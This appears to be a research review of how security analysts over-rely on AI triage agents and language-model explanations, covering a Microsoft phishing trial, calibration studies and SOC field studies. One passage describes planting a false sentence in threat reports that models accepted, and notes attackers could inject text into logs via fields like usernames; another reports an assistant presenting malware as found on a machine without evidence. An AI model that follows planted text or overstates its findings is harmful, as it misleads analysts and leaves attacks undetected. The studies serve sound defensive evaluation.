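| Aware | 56 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Available |

Each analyst sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless. The agent correctly classified four of the five malicious emails and 19 of the 20 harmless ones. All the analysts could inspect screenshots, the email's source text, its links and its attachments. The Aware group saw the verdict on the main screen and could open the justification as a separate text file. They also read a notice that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which were the exact rates for their 25 emails.

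### False all-clears and false accusations

The table shows how often analysts answered wrongly. The Control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its error rates show how hard the emails were to judge without help.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors, Aware | Errors, Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Malicious | Wrong | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless | Right | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
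| Harmless | Wrong | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

The Control group missed the malicious emails that the agent wrongly labelled safe about as often as it missed the other malicious emails, so those emails were no harder to recognise. The Aware group did slightly better than the Control group when the agent was right about a malicious email, and much worse when the agent was wrong. Security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) also worried most about attacks that a model might wrongly label safe and that analysts might miss by trusting it too much.

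Each analyst saw only one false all-clear, so the main result compares about 26 of 56 people in the Aware group with 9 of 52 in the Control group. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 46 percentage points.

False accusations had no clear effect on analysts' errors, and Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts. He also notes that the Aware group spent more time on malicious emails, an average of 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but its stated total of 50 seconds is too short for sorting 25 emails.) His conclusion is too strong for the data, because each analyst saw only one false accusation and the true effect could be anything from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 24-point increase.

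The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. People with this bias may overlook problems that a system fails to flag, or act on its wrong advice. The trial gives good evidence that analysts overlook unflagged problems, but leaves open whether they act on wrong advice.

### Was it the justification?

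The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the false justification, because the verdict changed with it and no group saw a verdict without a justification. Analysts also had to open a separate file to read the justification, and Bono does not report how many did. Some may have relied only on the words "not malicious" on the main screen.

The order of the emails may have contributed too. In the Aware group, the false all-clear always came after the fifth email, among 19 harmless ones, and a long run of harmless emails might have made analysts less careful. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rate would help to separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono planned this comparison, but the published error rates cover only the Aware and Control groups.

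An experiment with news headlines did measure the effects of the label and the explanation separately. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true a headline or trivia statement seemed, before and after an AI system gave its opinion. Some saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. For false headlines, a wrong label raised belief by an estimated 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation accounted for about 30% of the combined effect.

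The participants were members of the public, and the researchers had selected high-quality explanations, so the share could be quite different for analysts who have an email's files to examine. But expertise may not protect analysts much, since people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a misleading explanation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. They conclude that explanations written after the answer increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The evidence is stronger for correct answers, whose acceptance rose from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 58%, which could easily be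 chance with roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group.

When the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer, participants accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. A phishing agent could also give both sides by listing the most suspicious features of every email it clears. The agent's printed justification for a harmless email already does this a little by mentioning an unknown domain reputation and a first-time sender.

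### Trusting the agent was partly reasonable

The analysts had good reason to trust a "not malicious" verdict, because the notice said that such verdicts were 95% correct. Bono's scoring system also made it costly to disagree. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. If $p$ is the probability that an email is malicious, answering "malicious" earns more on average only if

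$$4p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.20$$

After a "not malicious" verdict, $p$ is 0.05. Suppose an analyst then examines the email and thinks it looks malicious. The Control group thought this of about 83% of malicious emails and 35% of harmless ones, so her impression multiplies the odds that the email is malicious by about 2.4 and raises $p$ to 0.11. An analyst with average judgement should therefore still have answered "harmless" to maximise her score. She would have needed stronger evidence to overrule the agent, such as a link to a site that plainly wasn't the supposed sender's.

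Pay also depended on how fast the analysts finished compared with the others, which was another reason not to investigate every all-clear.

The Aware group avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional malicious email it missed among those the agent had cleared. That was a good trade under Bono's scoring, which counted a malicious email as worth only four harmless ones, but in general it depends on how much harm a missed attack does. A stolen administrator password could cost a company far more than having analysts check 14 harmless emails.

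The individual mistakes still count as over-reliance. The Control group recognised 83% of the same kind of emails from the same files, so a proper check would usually have exposed the agent's error. Trusting the agent can be sensible on average and still let through the attacks the agent misses.

### What the agent improved

Bono's headline result is an F1 score of 0.93 in the Aware group, compared with 0.53 in the Control group. He calculated the 0.93 as if analysts had reviewed only the emails that the agent called malicious and the agent's verdict had stood for the rest. He also used the original 93 emails, on which the agent had made no mistakes.

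The agent alone would therefore have scored a perfect 1.00, but the analysts lowered this to 0.93 by rejecting 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts. The result shows that the agent did this task better than the analysts, but not that their review improved its verdicts.

Bono also calculated results for an agent with 80% precision and 80% recall. Precision is the share of "malicious" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious emails that the process catches. In this calculation, the analysts' review raised precision to 88% but reduced recall to 70%, which lowered the F1 score from the agent's own 0.80 to 0.77.

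The Control group's recall was 0.79. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated a loss of four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that the productivity gains had not reduced protection. But one of his research questions was whether recall would stay within about three percentage points of manual work. The estimated loss is larger than that, and a non-significant result does not rule out a still larger one.

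On the original emails, the Aware group identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, it identified 3.1 times as many. By comparing the Aware and Blind groups, Bono attributes 78% to 87% of this gain to the agent's sorting, which spared analysts the emails it had judged harmless. The rest came from knowing about the agent and seeing its verdicts and justifications. A SOC could therefore get most of the productivity gain from a sorted queue without explanations.

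### Should analysts review emails that the agent clears?

Bono responds to the missed emails by proposing that analysts not review what the agent judges harmless, because they will mostly agree with it anyway. He calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. The product also works this way. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent closes the alerts it considers false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for an analyst.

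However, the Aware analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, all of which would be missed without review. The following calculation applies the trial's error rates to 1,000 reported emails, assuming that 118 are malicious, the same proportion as in the original sample, and that the agent has 80% precision and recall. The agent would clear 882 emails, of which 24 would be malicious.

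| Who reviews the 882 cleared emails | Malicious emails caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 13 of 24 | About 120 |
| Analysts who don't see it | 20 of 24 | About 300 |

These figures partly support Bono, since analysts would have to read 882 emails to find 13 attacks, and would raise nine false alarms for each attack they found. In practice they might find fewer, because the emails the agent wrongly clears are probably better disguised than the ordinary malicious emails in Bono's false all-clears, and would also fool more people.

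But the protocol leaves a SOC with no protection against the agent's missed attacks, and no good way to count them. As a compromise, analysts could check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. At 50 emails per 1,000, this would catch only one or two attacks, but over several months it would show whether the agent's miss rate was rising.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. He published an unfavorable error rate for it, but also uses that result to support the product's existing design. Microsoft's promotional page for the product advertises "77% more accurate verdicts", which is the relative increase in F1 on the emails that the agent had classified correctly.

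Microsoft has renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent, and a preview version handles cloud and identity alerts as well as emails, including alerts about possible log tampering and accounts compromised after password guessing. It closes these alerts too if it considers them false alarms. The phishing trial provides no evidence about how accurate the agent is with these alerts, or how well analysts would notice its mistakes with them. Analysts can teach the agent by correcting its verdicts on emails, but not yet on the other alerts.

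In its guidance for preview versions of its agents, Microsoft advises customers to review an agent's decisions before acting on them. It adds that customers can easily reverse a change to an alert's status. However, a wrongly closed alert will be reopened only if someone looks at it again.

### Over-reliance with network records

A smaller study used data closer to logs. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity to classify network traffic as normal or an intrusion. None was a professional analyst. Each participant judged two samples alone and two with GPT-4, which they could question in a chat window.

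With GPT-4's help, the share of intrusions participants detected rose from 59% to 75%. In 14 cases, participants corrected a wrong answer after GPT-4 gave the right one. In five, they abandoned a right answer because GPT-4 was wrong, and in six they kept a wrong answer although GPT-4 was right. Five is a lot, given that only 13% of GPT-4's responses were incorrect and could have misled them.

In a separate phishing task, 34 participants used Llama 2 and were more likely to follow its advice when it sounded definite. The network study was too small to test this reliably, but Tariq and colleagues observed that confident wrong answers led to harmful over-reliance there too. Participants in both tasks chose their own questions, so neither task isolated the effect of an explanation.

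### What "accuracy" meant in the Security Copilot trials

Microsoft had already run several trials of Security Copilot, the assistant that includes the phishing agent. The company reported gains in accuracy, but it did not plant wrong answers to see whether users would notice.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 147 security professionals and 149 novices on two simulated attacks. Accuracy was their score on multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response. Professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 with Copilot and 9.07 without it, a gain of 7%, while novices gained 35%.

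Participants also wrote a summary of an incident, and those with Copilot could paste in text it had generated. A language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary included. Professionals with Copilot averaged 6.95 facts, and those without it averaged 4.67. The grading instructions did not include a check for ungrounded claims, so a summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones would have scored the same as a summary with only the seven correct facts.

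Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, graded written answers the same way and also used multiple-choice questions. With Copilot, "accuracy" across all the tasks was 34.5% higher and written answers contained 146% more of the key facts, but false statements again did not lower the score.

Other vendors' trials have a similar gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes a trial with 148 participants, some of whom used an assistant called Dropzone AI. In one scenario, those with the assistant decided correctly whether an alert needed further action in 97% of cases, compared with 68% for those without it. In another scenario, the figures were 85% and 63%. The article doesn't report whether the assistant was ever wrong, or what its users did if it was.

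## Confidence in wrong explanations: a placebo experiment and tests on threat reports

False all-clears made analysts in the Microsoft phishing trial miss more malicious emails (46% against 17%). A wrong explanation can also make readers more confident in a verdict than the evidence justifies. In five experiments that used language models in place of human readers, explanations clearly raised confidence in only one, but in another they made unreliable predictions harder to spot. There is clearer evidence that people trust an answer more when its explanation is longer or sounds more certain. Language models are often overconfident too, including when they extract facts from security reports.

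### How a score of 0.55 becomes "strongly suggests"

According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), confidence is calibrated if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct. A tool that gives each of 100 alerts an 80% chance of being an attack is overconfident if only 50 are attacks and underconfident if 95 are.

With a chat layer, three things need calibrating: the detector's score, how certain the chat layer's wording sounds, and the reader's confidence. In an invented example, a session scores 0.55, just above the threshold of 0.50. The base value is 0.10, a 40-gigabyte upload adds 0.40, and a new device adds 0.05. The SOC has investigated 100 earlier sessions with about the same score, and 20 were attacks. The chat layer writes, "The 40-gigabyte upload strongly suggests data theft." After reading this, the analyst puts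 the chance of an attack at 85%.

The extra certainty can come from the label or from the SHAP values. If the prompt contains only the label "anomalous", the language model can't tell a score of 0.55 from one of 0.99. A feature's share of the SHAP values shows only how much of the score's rise above the base value came from that feature. The upload produced 0.40 of the 0.45 rise, or 89%, and a language model could easily describe such a dominant feature as strong evidence. In a session that scored 0.11, one feature could account for the whole rise of 0.01.

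Adding the score to the prompt would help, but a score of 0.55 doesn't necessarily mean a 55% chance of an attack. Here the actual rate was 20%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes current detectors' confidence scores as usually miscalibrated. Some scores, such as the average surprise in Angdembay's detectors, aren't probabilities.

The words used to express confidence are another source of error. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 115 expressions of uncertainty from psychology studies, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. People took "toss-up" to mean 0.50 and "definite" to mean 0.99, so even a true 55% chance would be close to a toss-up. Language models use some of these words differently. "Possible", for example, often signals less uncertainty from a language model than from a person. Duan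 and colleagues also used the human values to predict which answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 were right. Their predictions were better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance for GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems.

### Measuring miscalibration

Researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ predictions into $M$ groups by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

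$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%, and 70% of the answers in each group are right. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.15. The first gap is overconfidence and the second is underconfidence, but the ECE does not distinguish between them.

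*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. In this example it is +0.05. The paper's main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score.

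### Five experiments with language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether narratives about their electricity forecasts were useful to a reader. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 first wrote narratives about 60 weekly forecasts. The same two models then acted as non-expert readers and made 2,730 judgments, rating their confidence in each from 1 to 5. No human took part in any of the five experiments.

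The table compares their judgments without and with a narrative. In both of the conditions compared, the readers also saw the forecast, the feature values and the SHAP values, and in most cases the forecasting model's average error:

| Reader's task | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
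| The same task, repeated for the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how changed features would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise forecasts made from unusual inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

Only two of these differences are statistically significant: the rise in confidence in the placebo test and the fall in accuracy with unusual inputs.

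The first experiment does not show that narratives inflate confidence. Readers who saw only the forecast and the feature values averaged 3.33 in confidence. Adding SHAP values and error figures raised the average to 3.81. With a narrative as well, it was 3.92, but that further increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

The fall in accuracy in the first experiment is probably not meaningful either. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it lacked a readable confidence rating, which happened in 13 of 120 judgments without a narrative and 38 of 240 with one. Among the remaining judgments, accuracy was 46.7% without a narrative and 46.5% with one.

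Lukassen and colleagues conclude that high-quality narratives did not help on any task. That fairly describes the results, but the results don't rule out a useful benefit. In the experiment with solved examples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of a correct answer runs from a 25% reduction to more than a fourfold increase. The readers were also poor at estimating errors. The forecast was off by between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, which is higher than every average in the first two experiments. Narratives may help more when readers can already do the task.

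### A narrative from the wrong week

The placebo test checks whether confidence rises because of a narrative's content or simply because a narrative is present. Some readers received the narrative written for the week in question, and others received one written for a different week. The GPT-4o narrative printed in the paper begins with the forecast and quotes several SHAP values, so a reader who compared a placebo like it with the data would have found that the numbers didn't match.

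Average confidence rose by 0.14 points with the right narrative (p = 0.0015) and by 0.09 with the wrong one (p = 0.051). With the wrong narrative, readers gave 15 judgments the top rating of 5, and 13 of those were wrong.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, drove the rise. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The placebo's effect just missed statistical significance. The difference between the two kinds of narrative was not significant either (p = 0.12), but this doesn't prove that they had the same effect. The two readers also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose more with the right narrative (from 3.62 to 3.90) than with the wrong one (to 3.71), while GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right narrative and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one.

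Bono ran a similar test on people by giving them false justifications, but he also changed the verdict. A placebo test in a SOC could keep each alert's verdict and swap only the explanations between alerts. If analysts were just as confident with the wrong explanation, they could not have been checking it against the log.

### Unusual inputs

For the last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the record of recent electricity use, giving weeks in the colder months abnormally low values and weeks in the warmer months abnormally high ones. They then reran the forecasting model, recalculated the SHAP values, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new narratives. Readers had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

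Readers recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative and 15% with one. Most of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o recognised 5% without a narrative and under 1% with one. On the unaltered weeks, readers correctly accepted at least 95% of the forecasts in both conditions.

Confidence did not rise significantly here, but it was a bad guide to accuracy. With a narrative, readers who rated their confidence 4 judged about 10% of the altered weeks correctly, while those who rated it 3 judged about 58% correctly.

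Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narratives made strange inputs sound sensible. The narratives could do this and still be faithful and grounded, because the forecasting model used the altered values. The prompt may also have contributed, because it required a statement of how much confidence the forecast deserved, but the error figures it included were averages over the test set. In the printed example, which concerns an ordinary week, GPT-4o wrote that the reader can "reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast was off by 33.

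A log detector could fail in the same way after a software update produces events that weren't in its training data. A high score would then mean little, but a chat layer given only the detector's test accuracy might still present the score as reliable. The researchers recommend showing a separate warning before the narrative when an input lies outside the usual range, so that fluent prose doesn't obscure the warning.

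### How people respond to longer and more certain text

People respond to the length and tone of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they had more confidence in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probabilities that the models had assigned to their own answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

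In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were most confident when an explanation began with "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in a bare statement of about nine words. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Laypeople in the study by Feustel and colleagues preferred a language model's fluent answers to templates, so readers may put too much trust in the kind of text they prefer.

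Most of these participants knew little about the subjects, whereas a security analyst can check an explanation against the log. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested 12 analysts and 12 graduate students on simulated security alerts. They classified 65% of alerts correctly with a bar showing the system's confidence, 71% with a prose explanation, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a combined display. The students tended to trust the prose too much, while some of the analysts hesitated to rely on it.

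These results only weakly support showing a confidence figure beside the prose. Each participant saw just four alerts per display, and the study had no condition without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report how often the system's recommendations were wrong. The study's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so a higher score doesn't mean their trust was better placed.

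### Extracting facts from threat reports

A chat layer may also use threat reports, which are written accounts of past attacks, to tell an analyst which group or weakness an alert could involve. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports averaging 3,009 words. Earlier studies had reported precision of 83% to 89%, but on texts of only 18 to 106 words.

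In one task, the models had to extract the attacking group, the campaign's start date, the attack method and the CVE codes (catalogue numbers for software vulnerabilities). Without example answers in the prompt, they named the right group in 87% to 89% of cases. They found 87% to 90% of the relevant CVE codes, but about 30% of the codes they gave were wrong. Reports often mention other groups and older attacks, and the models confused these with the current campaign. In a second task, the models had to supply facts about a group from its name and description, and they recalled at most 17% of the CVE codes.

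To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times with the most repeatable settings. The intervals for the average scores were at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for the second task. They describe the models as inconsistent, which seems harsh for extraction. But the method can also miss inconsistency, because the average stays the same when a new wrong answer is offset by a new right one. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because GPT-4o scored 0.72 for identifying campaigns in the main results, when its prompt included example answers, but between 0.69 and 0.70 in the ten repeats.

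They measured calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to its own words. When it extracted facts without example answers, the ECE ranged from 0.13 for attack methods to 0.28 for CVE codes. Adding example answers raised the ECE for all four kinds of fact. They call the models overconfident, but the ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For attacking groups, GPT-4o was right 87% of the time and its ECE was 0.16. If it was equally accurate in the calibration test, some of that error must have been underconfidence, because even 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.13.

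One result clearly showed overconfidence. After extra training on similar examples, GPT-4o got none of the CVE codes right in the second task, and its ECE was 0.91. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so GPT-4o's average confidence was about 91%. But the reported Brier score of 0.98 would require an average confidence of at least 98%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

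### Newer models

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, repeated the extraction test on the same reports in October 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their averages were above 80, but their accuracy was between 5% and 32%, depending on the model and the kind of fact. The ECE ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and GPT-6.1-Sol did no better than the two cheaper models.

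Newer models are not necessarily worse than GPT-4o. Qian counted every group, CVE code and method that a model extracted, but the answer key lists only the main ones for each campaign. GLM-5.3-Flash gave about 15 CVE codes per report, while the key had at most two. Mezzi and colleagues also used word probabilities, not stated confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on the other.

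The new study gives more detail about the kind of error. Two other language models classified a sample of the extracted items, and Qian used the results to estimate proportions for the whole set. About 66% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an older attack, and 20% were relevant to the campaign but missing from the key. Only 1.2% had no support in the report. Most of the wrong answers therefore came from the report, so a program that checked whether each item appeared there would have passed them.

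Qian got a better estimate of confidence by running each extraction five more times and counting how often the same item appeared. For CVE codes, this lowered the ECE of the two cheaper models from at least 0.84 to about 0.2.

However, agreement between runs is unreliable when the source is misleading. In 45 reports, Qian inserted a sentence that falsely linked a made-up vulnerability to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted it in 96% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them. Their stated confidence was about as high as for the real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still accepted the made-up vulnerability in 27% of cases when the sentence described it as unrelated. An attacker who can write text into a log, for instance through a username, might exploit the same weakness.

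Some newer models are well calibrated on other tasks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

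Difficulty may explain part of the contrast with threat reports. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same holds for log analysis, a chat layer's confidence will be least reliable on the alerts that analysts find hardest.

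Language models can make well-calibrated estimates about security. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the prompt included other agents' results on the same benchmark, and the models were estimating an overall rate. A chat layer has to judge a single alert, often without knowing how similar alerts turned out.

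### Stating uncertainty

One remedy is to match the wording to the probability that the language model assigns to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two matched, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. Participants' confidence was then closer to the models' accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

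Training can also change a model's stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training moved many of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers from high to low stated confidence without reducing the model's accuracy.

Both methods suit a language model that reaches its own verdict, but they are less suitable when a separate detector has raised the alert, because the chat layer's confidence in its sentence is not the probability of an attack. A SOC could estimate that probability from the outcomes of earlier alerts. For the session that scored 0.55, a program could insert the sentence "Of 100 earlier sessions with a similar score, 20 were attacks" in place of the language model's own wording of the likelihood.

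The SOC would have to investigate a sample of low-scoring sessions as well as alerts, and update the figures as its network changed. Qian found that confidence thresholds set on one collection of reports needed adjusting for a newer one. A calibrated number also has to differ between alerts to be useful. If 1% of a SOC's alerts are attacks, a tool that gives every alert a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help an analyst decide which to open first.

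Even a calibrated probability of attack would not show whether the explanation was faithful. The sentence about the 100 earlier sessions would be just as accurate if the chat layer had wrongly named the new device as the main reason for the alert.

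## Assistants in working security operations centres

Security analysts use language models in their daily work, mostly to find out what something in a log means or to improve their reports. Field studies record what analysts ask and how much of the output they keep, but contain little evidence about whether the explanations are correct or faithful. Such studies are also rare. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening security alerts and classed only a small subset as production or field evidence.

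### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

At eSentire, a company that detects and responds to attacks for its customers, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) sorted the queries by task and wording. The analysts were volunteers who used GPT-4 in a browser. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so it received only what they typed or pasted. Company rules prohibited them from entering confidential data.

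About 31% of the queries concerned commands, such as an instruction that had run on a customer's machine. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Judging by the wording, analysts asked what something did, what it meant, or for an explanation of it in about half of all queries. They asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious", in only about 4% of all queries and 3% of the 950 queries about commands. The requests for a verdict on commands all came from seven analysts.

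Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but GPT-4 also couldn't search the logs or look up who owned a machine, so there was little point in asking it for a verdict. Analysts might ask for verdicts more often if the tool could investigate.

Analysts could also get something close to a judgement by asking only what a command did. When they pasted in a command, GPT-4 often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many replies included risks and recommended actions.

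The researchers didn't measure how often the replies were correct. They coded the queries and used the replies only as context. They noticed that one analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors. If an analyst missed an error, the queries could easily show no sign of it. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 75% had only two or three. A short conversation could mean that the answer was good or that the analyst didn't question it.

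Usage was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the low-usage group. But the number of analysts using GPT-4 each month rose from 4 in May 2023 to 25 in February 2024, so a growing group evidently found it worth returning to.

### Recommendations that nobody requested

Microsoft Security Copilot can give an analyst recommendations without being asked a question. According to Microsoft's guide to investigating threats with the product, Copilot can automatically summarise an incident when someone opens it. The summary can include an overview of the attack, a timeline, the affected devices and users, and recommended actions. If the incident involves a suspicious script, Copilot can also explain it and give a verdict on it.

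The guide does not mention links from individual claims to log lines, the detector's reasons for the alert, or a stated level of confidence. The product may offer some of these, but the guide leaves the checking to the analyst. It advises comparing the analysis of a script with the device's timeline, the processes that ran and the network activity. It also advises analysts to review the searches that Copilot writes before acting on the results, and to treat its output as support, "not as the only source of truth".

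Microsoft's warnings are mainly about drastic actions. Its examples of when to validate a finding include isolating a production server, resetting a privileged account and escalating an incident to another team. They do not include closing an alert as harmless, although false all-clears were what misled analysts in the phishing trial.

### An assistant built inside a SOC

Two doctoral researchers worked as junior analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built an assistant for their colleagues. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this assistant, the SOC AI Companion. An analyst gives it a ticket, which is the SOC's record of an alert. A language model then searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, looks up outside addresses in threat databases, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. For most of the study the model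 was GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on the SOC's own hardware.

The Companion reaches its own verdict, so its report is a self-explanation. The detector's reason is often already in the ticket. In the printed example, the alert names the rule that fired, which looks for a particular pattern in web addresses. The analyst lacks the context to tell whether the match matters.

Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. At first they hardly used it. The draft reports gave the results of each lookup as text, and the analysts were unwilling to accept them even though they were accurate. One repeated every lookup by hand, which took away the benefit of the tool.

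The researchers then had the Companion attach a screenshot of each lookup's results page to the draft, as analysts already did in their own reports. The language model could write only text, so it could not have invented the image. Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 afterwards. Its share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

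The screenshots probably helped, since the researchers noticed an immediate change in attitude. But analysts were also writing their own instructions for the Companion, and in July the researchers revised the default report layout.

A screenshot shows what a lookup returned, but not whether the result is relevant to the alert. For example, one alert linked to a page about a known piece of malware as background reading. The Companion looked up that malware and reported it as if it had been on the university's machine, although its own search had found no matching activity there.

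### What the analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports, and in 35 they used it essentially word for word. Banstola and colleagues scored how similar each draft was to the final report. The median score was 96.7%, but a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50% because it mentioned the same addresses and machines.

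High reuse does not show that a draft was correct. Median reuse was 69.8% with the original instructions and 94.2% with the revised ones, which changed only the report's layout. It was 98.2% with instructions that analysts had written themselves. The tickets differed across the three groups, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but analysts seem more willing to keep a draft that looks like their own work.

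They were more selective about verdicts. The following table combines counts from different parts of the paper:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst's final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 harmless |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 harmless, 12 uncertain, 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 malicious, 1 uncertain, 7 harmless |

Analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, making 34 of them less serious, and never overruled a "harmless" verdict. Banstola and colleagues take these corrections as some reassurance that the analysts did not trust the Companion too much. The corrections do show that analysts read the drafts critically when the Companion flagged something as suspicious, but not that they would have noticed if it had wrongly called something harmless.

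No independent expert reviewed the tickets, and the analysts had read the Companion's report before they decided. If the Companion and the analyst had both missed an attack, the study would have counted it as agreement. All 38 "harmless" verdicts may still have been right, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless.

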